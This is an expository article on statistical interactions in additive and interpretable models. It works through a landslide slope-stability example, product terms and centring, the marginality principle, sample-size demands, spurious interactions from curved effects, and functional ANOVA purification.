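# Interaction terms in interpretable models: how feature products are detected and what they add to additive models

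## Additive models and what counts as an interaction

In statistics and machine learning, two features interact when the effect of one on a prediction depends on the value of the other. A feature is any measured input to a model, such as the steepness of a hillside or a year's rainfall. The effect of rain on landslides, for example, depends on steepness, because rain that barely disturbs a gentle slope can bring down a steep one. An additive model, which sums one contribution per feature, cannot represent this dependence. Such models are popular because a person can draw each contribution as a curve and read it. Much of the work on interactions tries to find the missing interactions and add them while keeping the model readable.

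### The additive model and its scale

An additive model predicts with a constant plus one function of each feature:

g(μ) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here μ is the average outcome the model predicts, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. Logistic regression is the special case for yes-or-no outcomes in which every curve is a straight line. Statisticians also use the name "generalized additive model" more loosely. *Using generalized additive models in the livestock animal sciences* (2025), for example, gives a general form in which a single function may take several features. The strict sense, with one feature per function, is the one that matters for interactions.

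The link function g sets the scale on which the model adds its terms, called the link scale. *Towards a general diffusion-based information quality assessment model* (2025) lists three common choices. The identity link leaves μ unchanged, so contributions add in the units of the outcome. The log link suits counts, and contributions add on the scale of the log expected count. The logit link suits yes-or-no outcomes, and contributions add on the log-odds scale, log(μ/(1−μ)).

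Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used to measure the model's output, so any claim that they do or don't needs to state the scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.05 only to about 0.13. A model can therefore be additive on its link scale while a feature's effect on the probability varies from case to case.

### A slope-stability example

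A formula from slope mechanics gives a small, exact case. It appears in *Landslide Susceptibility Modeling by Interpretable Neural Network* (2022), a study of the easternmost Himalaya that found precipitation times slope to be a leading control on landslides. The formula treats a hillside as an endless, even slope of soil without cohesion, and divides the forces driving the soil downhill by the forces resisting them:

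FI = (S/S₀) × k(W)

FI is the failure index; when it is above 1, the driving forces exceed the resisting forces and the soil slides. S is the slope as a gradient (metres of fall per metre of horizontal distance), and S₀ is the threshold slope, the steepest that dry soil can hold. W is wetness, the fraction of the soil's depth that is saturated, from 0 to 1. The factor k(W) measures how much water pressure in the soil promotes failure. If wet soil is twice as dense as water, k = 1/(1 − W/2), which rises from 1 in dry soil to 2 in saturated soil.

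Take a threshold slope of 0.8, about 39 degrees, and compare a gentle slope with a steep one:

| | Dry soil (k = 1) | Saturated soil (k = 2) | Added by saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope (S = 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Steep slope (S = 0.6) | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Saturation adds 0.25 on the gentle slope, which remains far from failure. On the steep slope it adds 0.75, enough to make the stable hillside fail. The difference between the two effects, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, is called the difference of differences and is the simplest measure of an interaction.

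No sum of a slope effect and a wetness effect can reproduce this table. If FI were a constant plus a function of slope plus a function of wetness, going from dry to saturated would add the same amount in both rows. Adding the separate effects of steepness (0.50) and saturation (0.25) to the value in the gentle, dry cell predicts 1.00 for the steep, saturated slope, right on the edge of failure, but the formula gives 1.50.

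Both features still have main effects. A main effect is the part of a prediction that depends on one feature alone, averaged over the others. Saturation adds 0.50 on average across the two slopes, and steepness adds 0.75 on average across the two soil conditions. These averages are correct, but neither equals the feature's effect on any particular hillside.

Epidemiologists make the same calculation with risks. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol write the difference of differences as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p is the risk of disease and the subscripts show whether each exposure is present (1) or absent (0). In their lung cancer data, the risk was 0.0011 with neither exposure, 0.0095 with smoking alone, 0.0067 with asbestos alone and 0.0450 with both. The interaction is therefore 0.0299, or about 30 more cases per thousand people than the two separate effects would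 add up to. That figure holds only on the scale of plain risks, just as the 0.50 holds only on the scale of FI, since taking logarithms of the slope table would remove its interaction altogether.

### From four cells to a whole surface

Most features take many values, and a definition has to cover all of them. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, use the mixed derivative, which measures how fast the effect of one feature changes as another feature moves. For a model's prediction F, features xⱼ and xₖ interact if

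E[(∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)²] > 0

where E is the average over the data's distribution of feature values. Squaring keeps a positive interaction in one region from cancelling a negative one elsewhere. For categories, which have no derivatives, Friedman and Popescu substitute finite differences, and with two categories per feature these are the difference of differences again.

The slope formula shows how the two definitions are related. Its mixed derivative with respect to S and k is 1/S₀, or 1.25, everywhere. Multiplying 1.25 by the difference between the two slopes (0.4) and the difference between the two values of k (1) gives the 0.50 in the table.

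When xⱼ and xₖ do not interact, F splits into a sum of two functions, one that leaves out xⱼ and one that leaves out xₖ. This is weaker than full additivity, where F is a sum of one function per feature, which requires that no features interact. Suppose a prediction equals slope times soil depth plus wetness times soil depth. Slope and wetness do not interact, since the effect of each does not depend on the other's value, but both interact with depth. Interactions can also involve three features jointly. For example, the slope–wetness interaction might be stronger in deep soil than in shallow soil, and then the third mixed derivative is not zero.

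### A product is one form of interaction

A product term is a model input formed by multiplying two features. People often use "product term" and "interaction" interchangeably. This is harmless for a two-by-two table, because a constant, two main effects and one product coefficient give the model four adjustable numbers, enough to match any four cells.

A product term can match an interaction at two values of wetness and still miss it at a third. If the steep slope is half saturated (W = 0.5), k is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and FI is exactly 1.00, so the soil just holds. Suppose a modeller instead represents the interaction with the product of slope and wetness, S × W, and chooses coefficients that match all four cells of the table. The model becomes FI = (S/S₀)(1 + W), which gives 1.125 for the half-saturated steep slope and so predicts failure. The true interaction is a product of slope and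 a curved function of wetness, and S × W only approximates it. Other interactions are further from any simple product. If saturation mattered only on gradients above 0.5, a product term would capture some of that effect and misplace the rest.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, treat the plain product x₁x₂ as one of several possible terms for testing departures from an additive model. They suggest that multiplying preliminary estimates of the two features' curves may work better. It would work better in the slope example, because the estimated wetness curve would already have the shape of k.

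Sometimes two features are coordinates of a point, as latitude and longitude are, and other axes would describe the same points equally well. Rotating the axes can then create or remove a product term, so Berrington de González and Cox think it may be best to study the response surface directly instead of splitting it into main effects and interactions.

### Correlation and causation

Interaction between features is different from correlation. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, illustrate the difference with a hospital example. Good ultrasound machines help doctors assess a fetus only if the staff know how to use them, so machines and training interact. Trained staff and clean floors are correlated because they tend to occur in the same hospitals, but they do not interact, because the value of training does not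 depend on how clean the floors are.

Correlation between features makes interactions harder to detect. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that if no hospital in the data has good machines and untrained staff, nobody can estimate the effect of that combination. A similar problem can arise in the slope-stability model. Steep ground drains faster, so wetness falls as the slope increases, other things equal. Steep, saturated sites may therefore be scarce in a dataset, although they are needed to detect the interaction.

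An interaction in a model does not establish a mechanism. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) quotes the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who describes statistical interaction as a departure from a model's underlying form. Berrington de González and Cox call the word "interaction" somewhat unfortunate because it suggests biological synergy or antagonism that the statistics do not imply.

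A causal interaction concerns what would happen if someone set both factors. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, defines it using the average outcomes the same population would have with both treatments, with each alone and with neither. The interaction is the usual difference of differences, calculated from these four averages. Estimating them from observational data requires adjusting for common causes of either factor and the outcome, and for common causes of the two factors.

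VanderWeele (2009), in *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification*, contrasts causal interaction with effect modification, where the effect of a single intervention varies across groups. Either can occur without the other. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug that works better in people with one hair colour. If hair colour is merely associated with a gene that alters the response, dyeing someone's hair would not change the drug's effect. The coefficient of a product term might measure effect modification, causal interaction, both or neither, depending on which confounders the analyst has controlled for.

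The slope formula describes a mechanism because it is derived from a balance of forces. A statistical model that multiplies rainfall by slope is weaker evidence of a mechanism, because the product could improve predictions even if rainfall is only a proxy for soil depth or vegetation.

### Black boxes, partial dependence and accuracy

Some of the most accurate models contain interactions that nobody wrote down, which makes them useful places to look. Two types come up repeatedly.

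The first is an ensemble of boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases with questions about single features (is the gradient above 0.5?) and assigns one prediction to each final group, or leaf. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to reduce the remaining error of the running total and then adding a scaled-down version of it. Friedman and Popescu show how tree size limits interactions. A tree with two leaves uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees is an additive model. A tree with L leaves can combine up to L − 1 features. Larger trees permit interactions but don't guarantee them, because interactions in different trees can cancel out. Friedman and Popescu therefore examine the predictions of the whole ensemble rather than individual trees.

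Neural networks pass features through layers of units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit that receives both slope and wetness can make the effect of one depend on the other. *Landslide Susceptibility Modeling by Interpretable Neural Network* notes that a deep network would probably learn an interaction between slope and climate, but the interaction would be implicit in the weights, where a user could not easily extract it.

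Partial dependence is a way to summarise either type of model from its predictions alone. It is the model's mean prediction when one or two chosen features take set values and the rest keep their values in the data:

F̂ₛ(xₛ) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(xₛ, xᵢ,rest)

The subscript s marks the chosen features, N is the number of cases, and xᵢ,rest holds the remaining features of case i. To get the point on the slope curve at 0.2, an analyst sets every case's slope to 0.2, runs the model on all the cases and averages the results. Repeating this at other slopes gives the rest of the curve. If the data consist of the four cells in the slope table, the curve is 0.375 at a slope of 0.2 and 1.125 at 0.6, and the rise of 0.75 is the main effect of slope. The curve doesn't show that the rise is 0.50 in dry soil and 1.00 in saturated soil. Choosing slope and wetness together produces a surface that does show this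 difference.

Whether an interaction improves prediction is a separate question. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of landslides that a model flags against the share of stable sites that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If two landslide sites receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three stable sites receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the landslide site ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still give badly wrong probabilities.

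The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. With p features there are p(p−1)/2 pairs. The 15 features in the Himalayan study make 105 pairs and 455 triples, while 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, nearly all of which may be irrelevant.

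## The product term in a regression

The usual way to put an interaction into a regression is to add a product term:

y = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂

Here y is the prediction on the link scale. If x₁ rises by one unit while x₂ is fixed, y changes by b + d·x₂, so the slope of x₁ depends on x₂. The coefficient d is the change in that slope per unit of x₂. It is also the change in the slope of x₂ per unit of x₁, because d is the mixed derivative of y. The coefficient b is the slope of x₁ only when x₂ = 0.

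People often misread b as an overall effect. A commenter on Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a published study of whether leadership helps hospitals learn from safety events. The study coded small hospitals as 0 and large ones as 1. The leadership coefficient was roughly 1 and the product coefficient roughly −1, so the effect was roughly 1 in small hospitals and roughly zero in large ones. But the study concluded that leadership matters in general, and matters more in small hospitals.

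### Moving the zero point

Suppose a landslide model, with coefficients invented for illustration, gives

log-odds = −5 − 0.2P + 1·S + 2·P·S

where P is annual precipitation in metres and S is the slope as a gradient. The precipitation coefficient is negative, as if rain held hillsides together. But −0.2 applies only to perfectly flat ground, where landslides don't happen. At a gradient of 0.4 another metre of rain adds −0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the log-odds, and at 0.6 it adds 1.0.

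Centring makes the coefficients easier to read. The analyst subtracts a typical value from each feature before multiplying, and the following identity shows what happens to the model:

a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)·x₁ + (c + dα)·x₂ + d·(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

Whatever values of α and β the analyst subtracts, the constant and the two single-feature coefficients adjust, while d and every prediction stay the same. With typical values of 2 metres of rain and a gradient of 0.4, the landslide model becomes:

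| | Product P × S | Product (P − 2)(S − 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5 | −6.6 |
| Precipitation | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Slope | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds at P = 3, S = 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The precipitation coefficient is now the effect of rain on a typical hillside. Its standard error and significance change too, because it measures a different effect. Centring also reduces the correlation between the product and its two parts, but this doesn't make the estimate of the interaction more precise, as analysts sometimes hope. The two models fit the data identically, and d keeps the same standard error.

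If the analyst had subtracted 0.1 from the gradient instead, the precipitation coefficient would have been zero. How a prediction divides into main effects and a product therefore depends on where the analyst sets each variable's zero, unless another rule fixes the division. Purification fixes it by averaging over the data.

### Keeping the main effects

Under the principle of marginality, a model with a product term should also include each of the two features on its own. The principle goes back to *Reformulation of Linear Models* (Nelder, 1977), where a compound term A.B represents the interaction of A and B only if both main effects are also in the model, and has a different meaning if they are not.

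The shift identity is the main argument for including the main effects alongside a product term. *The Limits of Marginality* (Heathcote and Matzke, 2023) gives an example with a feature X and a temperature. In Celsius the model is 160 + 160X + 9C + 9XC. In Fahrenheit the same model is 5F + 5XF, with no constant and no separate X term. Whether X needs its own term therefore depends on the temperature scale. A second reason is that a product of two positive features usually rises with each of them, so if the main effects are missing, the product term can pick up their influence and make it look like an interaction.

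The argument assumes that zero is an arbitrary point on the feature's scale, which is not always true. Heathcote and Matzke recount Nelder's later example of a drug and a second substance that only strengthens the drug. At a dose of zero the second substance has nothing to act on, so it makes sense for a model to include a dose term and a product term but no separate term for the second substance. The slope-stability formula has the same structure. On flat ground the failure index is zero however wet the soil is, and the approximation FI = (S/S₀)(1 + W) contains slope and slope times wetness but no wetness term. If the analyst standardises the features first, the model needs the separate term again, because zero then means "average" instead of "none".

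Morris, van Smeden and Pham (2023), in *The marginality principle revisited*, object that the terms counted as basic depend on which quantities happened to be measured. Heart rate is a ratio of beats to minutes, but nobody insists that a model include beats and minutes as separate terms. They also revive a challenge that Dennis Lindley put to Nelder in 1977. In Lindley's example, the yield in a two-by-two table is 3 or 5 depending only on the second factor. If that factor is replaced by one that records whether the two original factors were at the same level, the four yields stay the same, but neither factor has a main effect and all the variation is interaction. Nelder replied that such recodings, like rotated axes, may make no practical sense.

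Lindley's algebra is right, but it matters little for rainfall and steepness, which have obvious measurements of their own. Keeping both main effects adds at most two coefficients. Venables (2000) takes a similar view in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, conceding that the principle is not totally rigid but holding that "in all common practical situations the sensible thing is to respect it". Methods that choose among many candidate products, such as the lasso, can enforce the principle through a rule called heredity.

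### Testing for a product

Analysts usually test whether the data are compatible with d = 0, using a t-test or a likelihood-ratio test. The t-test divides the estimate of d by its standard error. In a large sample, a ratio beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without the product and doubles the difference in maximised log-likelihood. With one extra coefficient, the 5% threshold is 3.84. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary linear regression, apart from small-sample approximations, but can disagree somewhat in logistic regression. Moving the features' zero points affects neither test, provided the main effects are in the model.

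To find the values of x₂ at which the effect of x₁ differs from zero, analysts plot b + d·x₂ against x₂ with a confidence band. A significant d doesn't identify these values. The band's width at each point depends on the variances of the estimates of b and d and on their covariance. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) explains that the usual 95% band is pointwise. It has 95% coverage at each fixed value of x₂, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% coverage of the whole line at once.

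Tukey's one-degree-of-freedom test handles a harder case, a table of rows and columns with a single observation in each cell. A fully general interaction would use one adjustable number for every cell and leave nothing with which to estimate the noise. The statistician John Tukey therefore allowed only one form of interaction:

yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + λ·αᵢβⱼ + error

The αᵢ are row effects, the βⱼ are column effects, and λ is the only extra coefficient. The analyst fits the additive part from the row and column averages, then multiplies each estimated row effect by each estimated column effect. The analyst then checks whether these products explain the residuals better than chance would.

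Suppose someone measured the failure index at gradients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in dry, half-saturated and saturated soil. The true index is a function of slope times a function of wetness. Tukey's form fits any such table exactly, with λ equal to 1 divided by the table's mean (here 1/0.72, or about 1.38). Tukey's product therefore captures the curved wetness effect that S × W misses, much as Berrington de González and Cox's product of estimated curves would.

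Tukey's test has little power to detect interactions of other shapes. In a larger version of Lindley's recoded table, with an interaction but no main effects, the estimated row and column effects would be close to zero, and so would their products. The test would then have almost no chance of finding the interaction.

### Why interactions need so much data

Even a test for the right form of interaction often misses it because there is too little data. Gelman derives this problem from a balanced experiment on N people. Half receive a treatment, and each arm has equal numbers from groups A and B. Outcomes have standard deviation σ within each cell.

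The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each. Its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference of differences among four averages of N/4 people each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect.

If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true value.

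The factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes. In Gelman's default case, the treatment effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, so the effects average 20 and differ by 10. With effects of 30 and 10 the factor drops to 4, and with 40 and 0 it is 1. *Interaction analyses* (2019) appears to contradict Gelman because it uses standardised units when it states that an interaction half as large as a main effect needs only 4 times the sample. If both features are coded as −1 and +1, the main-effect coefficient is half the difference between arms (10 in the default case), the product coefficient is a quarter of the difference of differences (2.5), and the two standard errors are equal. An interaction half as large as the main effect in Gelman's units is therefore a quarter as large in these units, and both calculations give 16.

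Researchers often meet the problem in a follow-up study, when they want to show that some condition removes an effect they have already found. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if the first study had 80% power, a follow-up with the same number of people per cell has 51% power, even when the condition removes the effect entirely. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the follow-up to a study of 100 people needs 800.

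### Products that stand in for curves

A product term can be large and highly significant even when the features do not interact at all. This can happen when the features are correlated and one of them has a curved effect. More data makes this problem worse, although it fixes low power.

Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with correlation ρ = 0.8, and let y = x₁². The second feature plays no part in y. Now regress y on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. By symmetry, x₁² is uncorrelated with x₁ and with x₂, and so is the product, which leaves the product coefficient as a simple ratio:

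d = Cov(x₁², x₁x₂) / Var(x₁x₂) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²) = 1.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.98

The share of variance explained is R² = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²), or about 0.78. The regression gives two main effects of zero and a strong interaction, which a t-test will find highly significant in a large sample. The product fits well because x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, which makes x₁x₂ strongly correlated with x₁². Adding x₁² to the regression reduces the product coefficient to zero.

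Matuschek and Kliegl (2017), in *On the ambiguity of interaction and nonlinear main effects*, show the same thing in simulated data. They drew 5,000 cases of two features correlated at about 0.70, made the outcome the square of the first plus substantial noise, and got a product coefficient of 0.955 with a t-value of 15. Conversely, a true product can show up as a squared main effect if the model omits the product.

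Matuschek and Kliegl then re-analysed survey data from 7,748 young Americans, relating the years of schooling they expected to complete to their mothers' and fathers' education. The parents' education levels correlate at about 0.67. With straight-line main effects, the product coefficient was positive (t = 11.8), as if having two educated parents added more than the sum of their separate effects. When they added the squares of both parents' education levels, the coefficient turned negative (t = −3.8). When they let the main effects take any smooth shape, the interaction vanished.

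Adding squared terms is a sensible precaution, but it fully solves the problem only if the features are linearly related. If x₂ follows x₁² and the outcome follows x₁³, the regression can still show a spurious product effect. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that observational data alone cannot always distinguish a true interaction from a nonlinear effect of a single feature, and that only an experiment that makes the features independent can. Nobody can assign rainfall to hillsides, so a precipitation–slope product in a landslide model is suspect if steeper ground is also wetter and the model includes only a linear term for slope.

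Omitted products cause a related bias. Blackwell and Olson point out in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions* that the coefficient on a lone product can include the effects of omitted interactions between one of its features and other variables in the model. If rain mattered more in loose soil, and loose soil lay mostly on steep ground, a model with a rain–slope product but no rain–soil product would attribute the interaction to slope.

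### How published product terms held up

In 2019 the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu checked how reliable product terms were in their field's research. They searched five leading journals for articles from 2006 to 2015 that based a claim on a product with at least one continuous feature in a linear model. They replicated 46 interactions from 22 articles with usable data.

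Their main tool, the binning estimator, does not assume that the effect of x₁ changes along a straight line as x₂ changes. It splits the cases into thirds by x₂ (low, medium and high) and estimates the effect of x₁ at the median of each third. They checked each interaction for three failures: no significant difference between the effects at low and high x₂, a claim that extrapolates far beyond most of the data, and a significant departure from the straight line. Of the 41 interactions with enough data for all three checks, 4 passed every check, 12 failed one, 18 failed two and 7 failed all three. In roughly 70% of interactions, the effects at low and high x₂ were not significantly different.

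One example came from a field experiment in Vietnam that published online profiles of randomly chosen legislators. The original analysis found that publicity made legislators ask fewer questions in provinces with high internet use. Very few legislators came from such provinces, and after Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu removed four observations, less than 0.9% of the data, the interaction disappeared.

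The 70% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Estimating effects separately in each third is less efficient than fitting one line, so some real interactions will fail the low-versus-high check for lack of power. The extrapolation failures are harder to explain this way.

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn objected on Data Colada that the binning estimator also has the squared-feature problem, because it still assumes straight lines within each third. With y = x₁² and a correlation of 0.5 between the features, it produces a false interaction, as the ordinary product does. Simonsohn ran 300 simulated scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, and in several of them the binning estimator gave false positives more than 70% of the time. *Interacting With Curves*, a paper by Simonsohn, reports that the ordinary linear model can do worse, with a false-positive rate of 100% in some realistic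 cases. Simonsohn recommends fitting a flexible surface in both features instead. If he is right, some of the interactions that passed the 2019 checks may also be spurious.

Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, replied that Simonsohn had compared their estimates with the wrong target. Their target is the conditional marginal effect, the average effect of a small change in x₁ among cases with a given x₂. Because typical values of x₁ differ between low-x₂ and high-x₂ cases, a curved effect of x₁ will have a different average in each group even if x₂ has no influence on it. They add that testing whether x₂ itself alters the effect requires much stronger assumptions, including something close to random assignment of x₂.

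Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, replied that researchers who study interactions want to hold everything else constant. In the post's example, professors rate applicants by the logarithm of a test score and never look at research experience. Experienced applicants tend to have higher scores, where an extra point raises the rating less. The binning estimator therefore shows test scores mattering less for experienced applicants, and a department head could wrongly infer that the professors had considered experience. If experience and scores are negatively correlated instead, the estimator shows the opposite interaction, even though the rating rule is the same.

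Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, treats both targets as legitimate and works out when they differ. They are the same if x₁ has the same distribution at every level of x₂, or if its effects are linear. Otherwise the choice depends on the question. Someone planning for a hotter climate may want to know which group would suffer more from additional heat, given how much heat each already experiences. Someone studying whether richer people can protect themselves from heat better should compare people at equal exposure. The second comparison matches the mixed-derivative definition of an interaction.

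Serrano-Serrat also shows that an ordinary product term can fail to capture either the true interaction or the conditional marginal effect. In the squared-feature example, the true interaction is zero. The conditional marginal effect of x₁ is the average of 2x₁ among cases with a given x₂, which is 1.6·x₂. The regression estimate, 0.98·x₂, matches neither. Serrano-Serrat recommends fitting a model that allows the effect of x₁ to be nonlinear, then calculating whichever quantity the question calls for.

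## Separating an interaction from main effects and from the choice of scale

In a regression with a product term, moving a feature's zero point changes the main effects but not the product coefficient. The problem is worse in more flexible models. Suppose a model adds a curve for slope, a curve for wetness and a free-form surface over both. Any part of the slope curve can move into the surface without changing the predictions, so it is impossible to tell from the surface alone how much of it is interaction.

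### The functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) fixes the division with an averaging rule. It splits a model's prediction into a constant, main effects, pair effects and higher terms:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Every term after the constant must average to zero over each of its own features. The slope curve, for example, must average to zero over the data. The slope–wetness surface must average to zero over wetness at every fixed slope, and over slope at every fixed wetness. A surface that meets both conditions is the pure interaction, because it contains nothing that a function of slope alone or wetness alone could express.

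If the features are independent, simple averages give the terms:

f₀ = E[F]

fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[F | xⱼ] − f₀

fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[F | xⱼ, xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀

Here E[F | xⱼ] is the average prediction among cases with a given value of xⱼ. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern, each subtracting the lower-order terms for its features. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of F, and each term has a definite share. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the case of independent features to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948.

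### Purification step by step

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give an algorithm that puts a fitted model into this form. It works on models whose terms are tables of numbers. Boosted trees qualify because they cut each feature into bins. For a table in two features, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the weighted mean of each row, weighting each cell by its share of the data. Subtract the mean from the row and add it to the main effect of the row feature.
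2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat, since changing the columns can disturb the row means, until every row and column has a mean of zero.
4. Subtract the mean of each main effect and add it to the constant.

Every subtraction has a matching addition, so no prediction changes. If the model has three-feature terms, the algorithm purifies those first, then adds what it removed to the two-feature terms.

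The logical function AND is 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has no main effects, only a table of AND's values, and that all four combinations of the features are equally common. The row means are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting them leaves (0, 0) in the first row and (−0.5, 0.5) in the second. The column means are now −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The rows still average zero, so the algorithm only has to centre the main effects.

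The same steps work for OR, which is 1 if at least one feature is 1, and for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one is:

| | Constant | Each main effect, at 0 and at 1 | Pure interaction, features equal | Pure interaction, features different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| XOR | 0.50 | 0, 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

AND and OR have identical main effects, and their pure interactions are the same half-size XOR pattern with opposite signs. The identity AND = x₁ + x₂ − OR explains why. It also means that replacing an AND term with two main effects and a negative OR term leaves the predictions unchanged. Lengerich and colleagues show four versions of one such function whose tables seem to contradict each other.

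The pure interaction accounts for only a third of the variance of AND, even though neither feature has any effect without the other. The two main effects account for a third each. In XOR, the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

### How fast purification converges

With equal weights, a single pass over the rows and columns is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues state that the amount still to move at least halves with each iteration, but it shrinks more slowly when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two yes-or-no features agree in 90% of cases, split evenly between both 1 and both 0, so that their correlation is 0.8. Each full pass multiplies the remaining row and column means by the square of the correlation, which leaves 64% of them.

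The algorithm still converges, and in this example the remainder falls below 1% after 11 passes. In the paper's simulations, nearly all of the movement happened in the first iteration, but those simulations drew the weights at random, cell by cell, which makes strong correlation between the features unlikely.

### What purification changed in real models

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model. XGB2 consists of boosted trees just deep enough to combine two features. A GA2M is an additive model plus selected two-feature functions, and it fits the main effects before the pairs.

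The clearest misreading came from an XGB2 model of California house prices, whose raw surface for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. The influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas caused this error, and purification removed it.

Purification reversed the signs of many main effects in boosted-tree (XGB2) models of COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending that guides bail decisions. The new signs matched those in GA2Ms, although the strength of the effects still depended on the choice of weights.

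Fitting main effects first reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function that appears in many interactions. Near a blood urea nitrogen value of 50, the risk could be interpreted differently depending on the weights used.

Purification can also change how a simulation is interpreted. A 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can find interactions between genetic variants, and the results looked discouraging. In the "interaction only" simulation, the coefficients were 0 for each of the two variants and 1 for their product, while in the "synergistic" simulation all three were 1. After purification with equal weights, both simulations have a pure interaction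 of 0.25, but the main effects are 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Lengerich and colleagues therefore conclude, more optimistically, that when interactions are equally strong, the forests find the ones whose features have stronger main effects.

### How much of a product is interaction

The functional ANOVA also shows what a raw product contains. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent positive features with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Their product splits into four parts:

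x₁x₂ = μ₁μ₂ + μ₂(x₁ − μ₁) + μ₁(x₂ − μ₂) + (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)

These are the constant, two main effects and the pure interaction. The main effects have variances μ₂²σ₁² and μ₁²σ₂², and the interaction has variance σ₁²σ₂². Dividing each by μ₁²μ₂² leaves only the coefficients of variation, c₁ = σ₁/μ₁ and c₂ = σ₂/μ₂:

interaction's share of variance = c₁²c₂² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₁²c₂²)

| c₁ | c₂ | Pure interaction's share |
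|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

When two features vary little relative to their means, their product consists almost entirely of main effects. The formula also applies to AND, which is the product of two yes-or-no features, each with a coefficient of variation of 1 when yes and no are equally common.

A product term may get a high importance score mostly because of main effects. For example, if a model takes precipitation times slope as a raw input, that input's score may come largely from the separate effects of precipitation and slope. If the two features are independent, centring both before multiplying removes the main effects from the product, and all of the product's variance is then interaction.

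### Changing the weights

The shares also depend on how common each combination is. Suppose the two features in AND are independent and each equals 1 with probability p. The pure interaction's share of the variance is then (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 82% when p is 0.1 and 5% when p is 0.9. The difference of differences is 1 in both cases. Identical models can therefore have very different variance shares in two studies if the populations differ.

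XOR has main effects as soon as the data are unbalanced. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p = 0.6, changing either one from 0 to 1 lowers the average outcome by 0.2. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, prove that a feature's part in an interaction contributes nothing to its average effect only when its influence cancels exactly over the other features. They argue that real data are seldom so perfectly balanced. A nonzero contribution can still be too small to detect in a limited sample.

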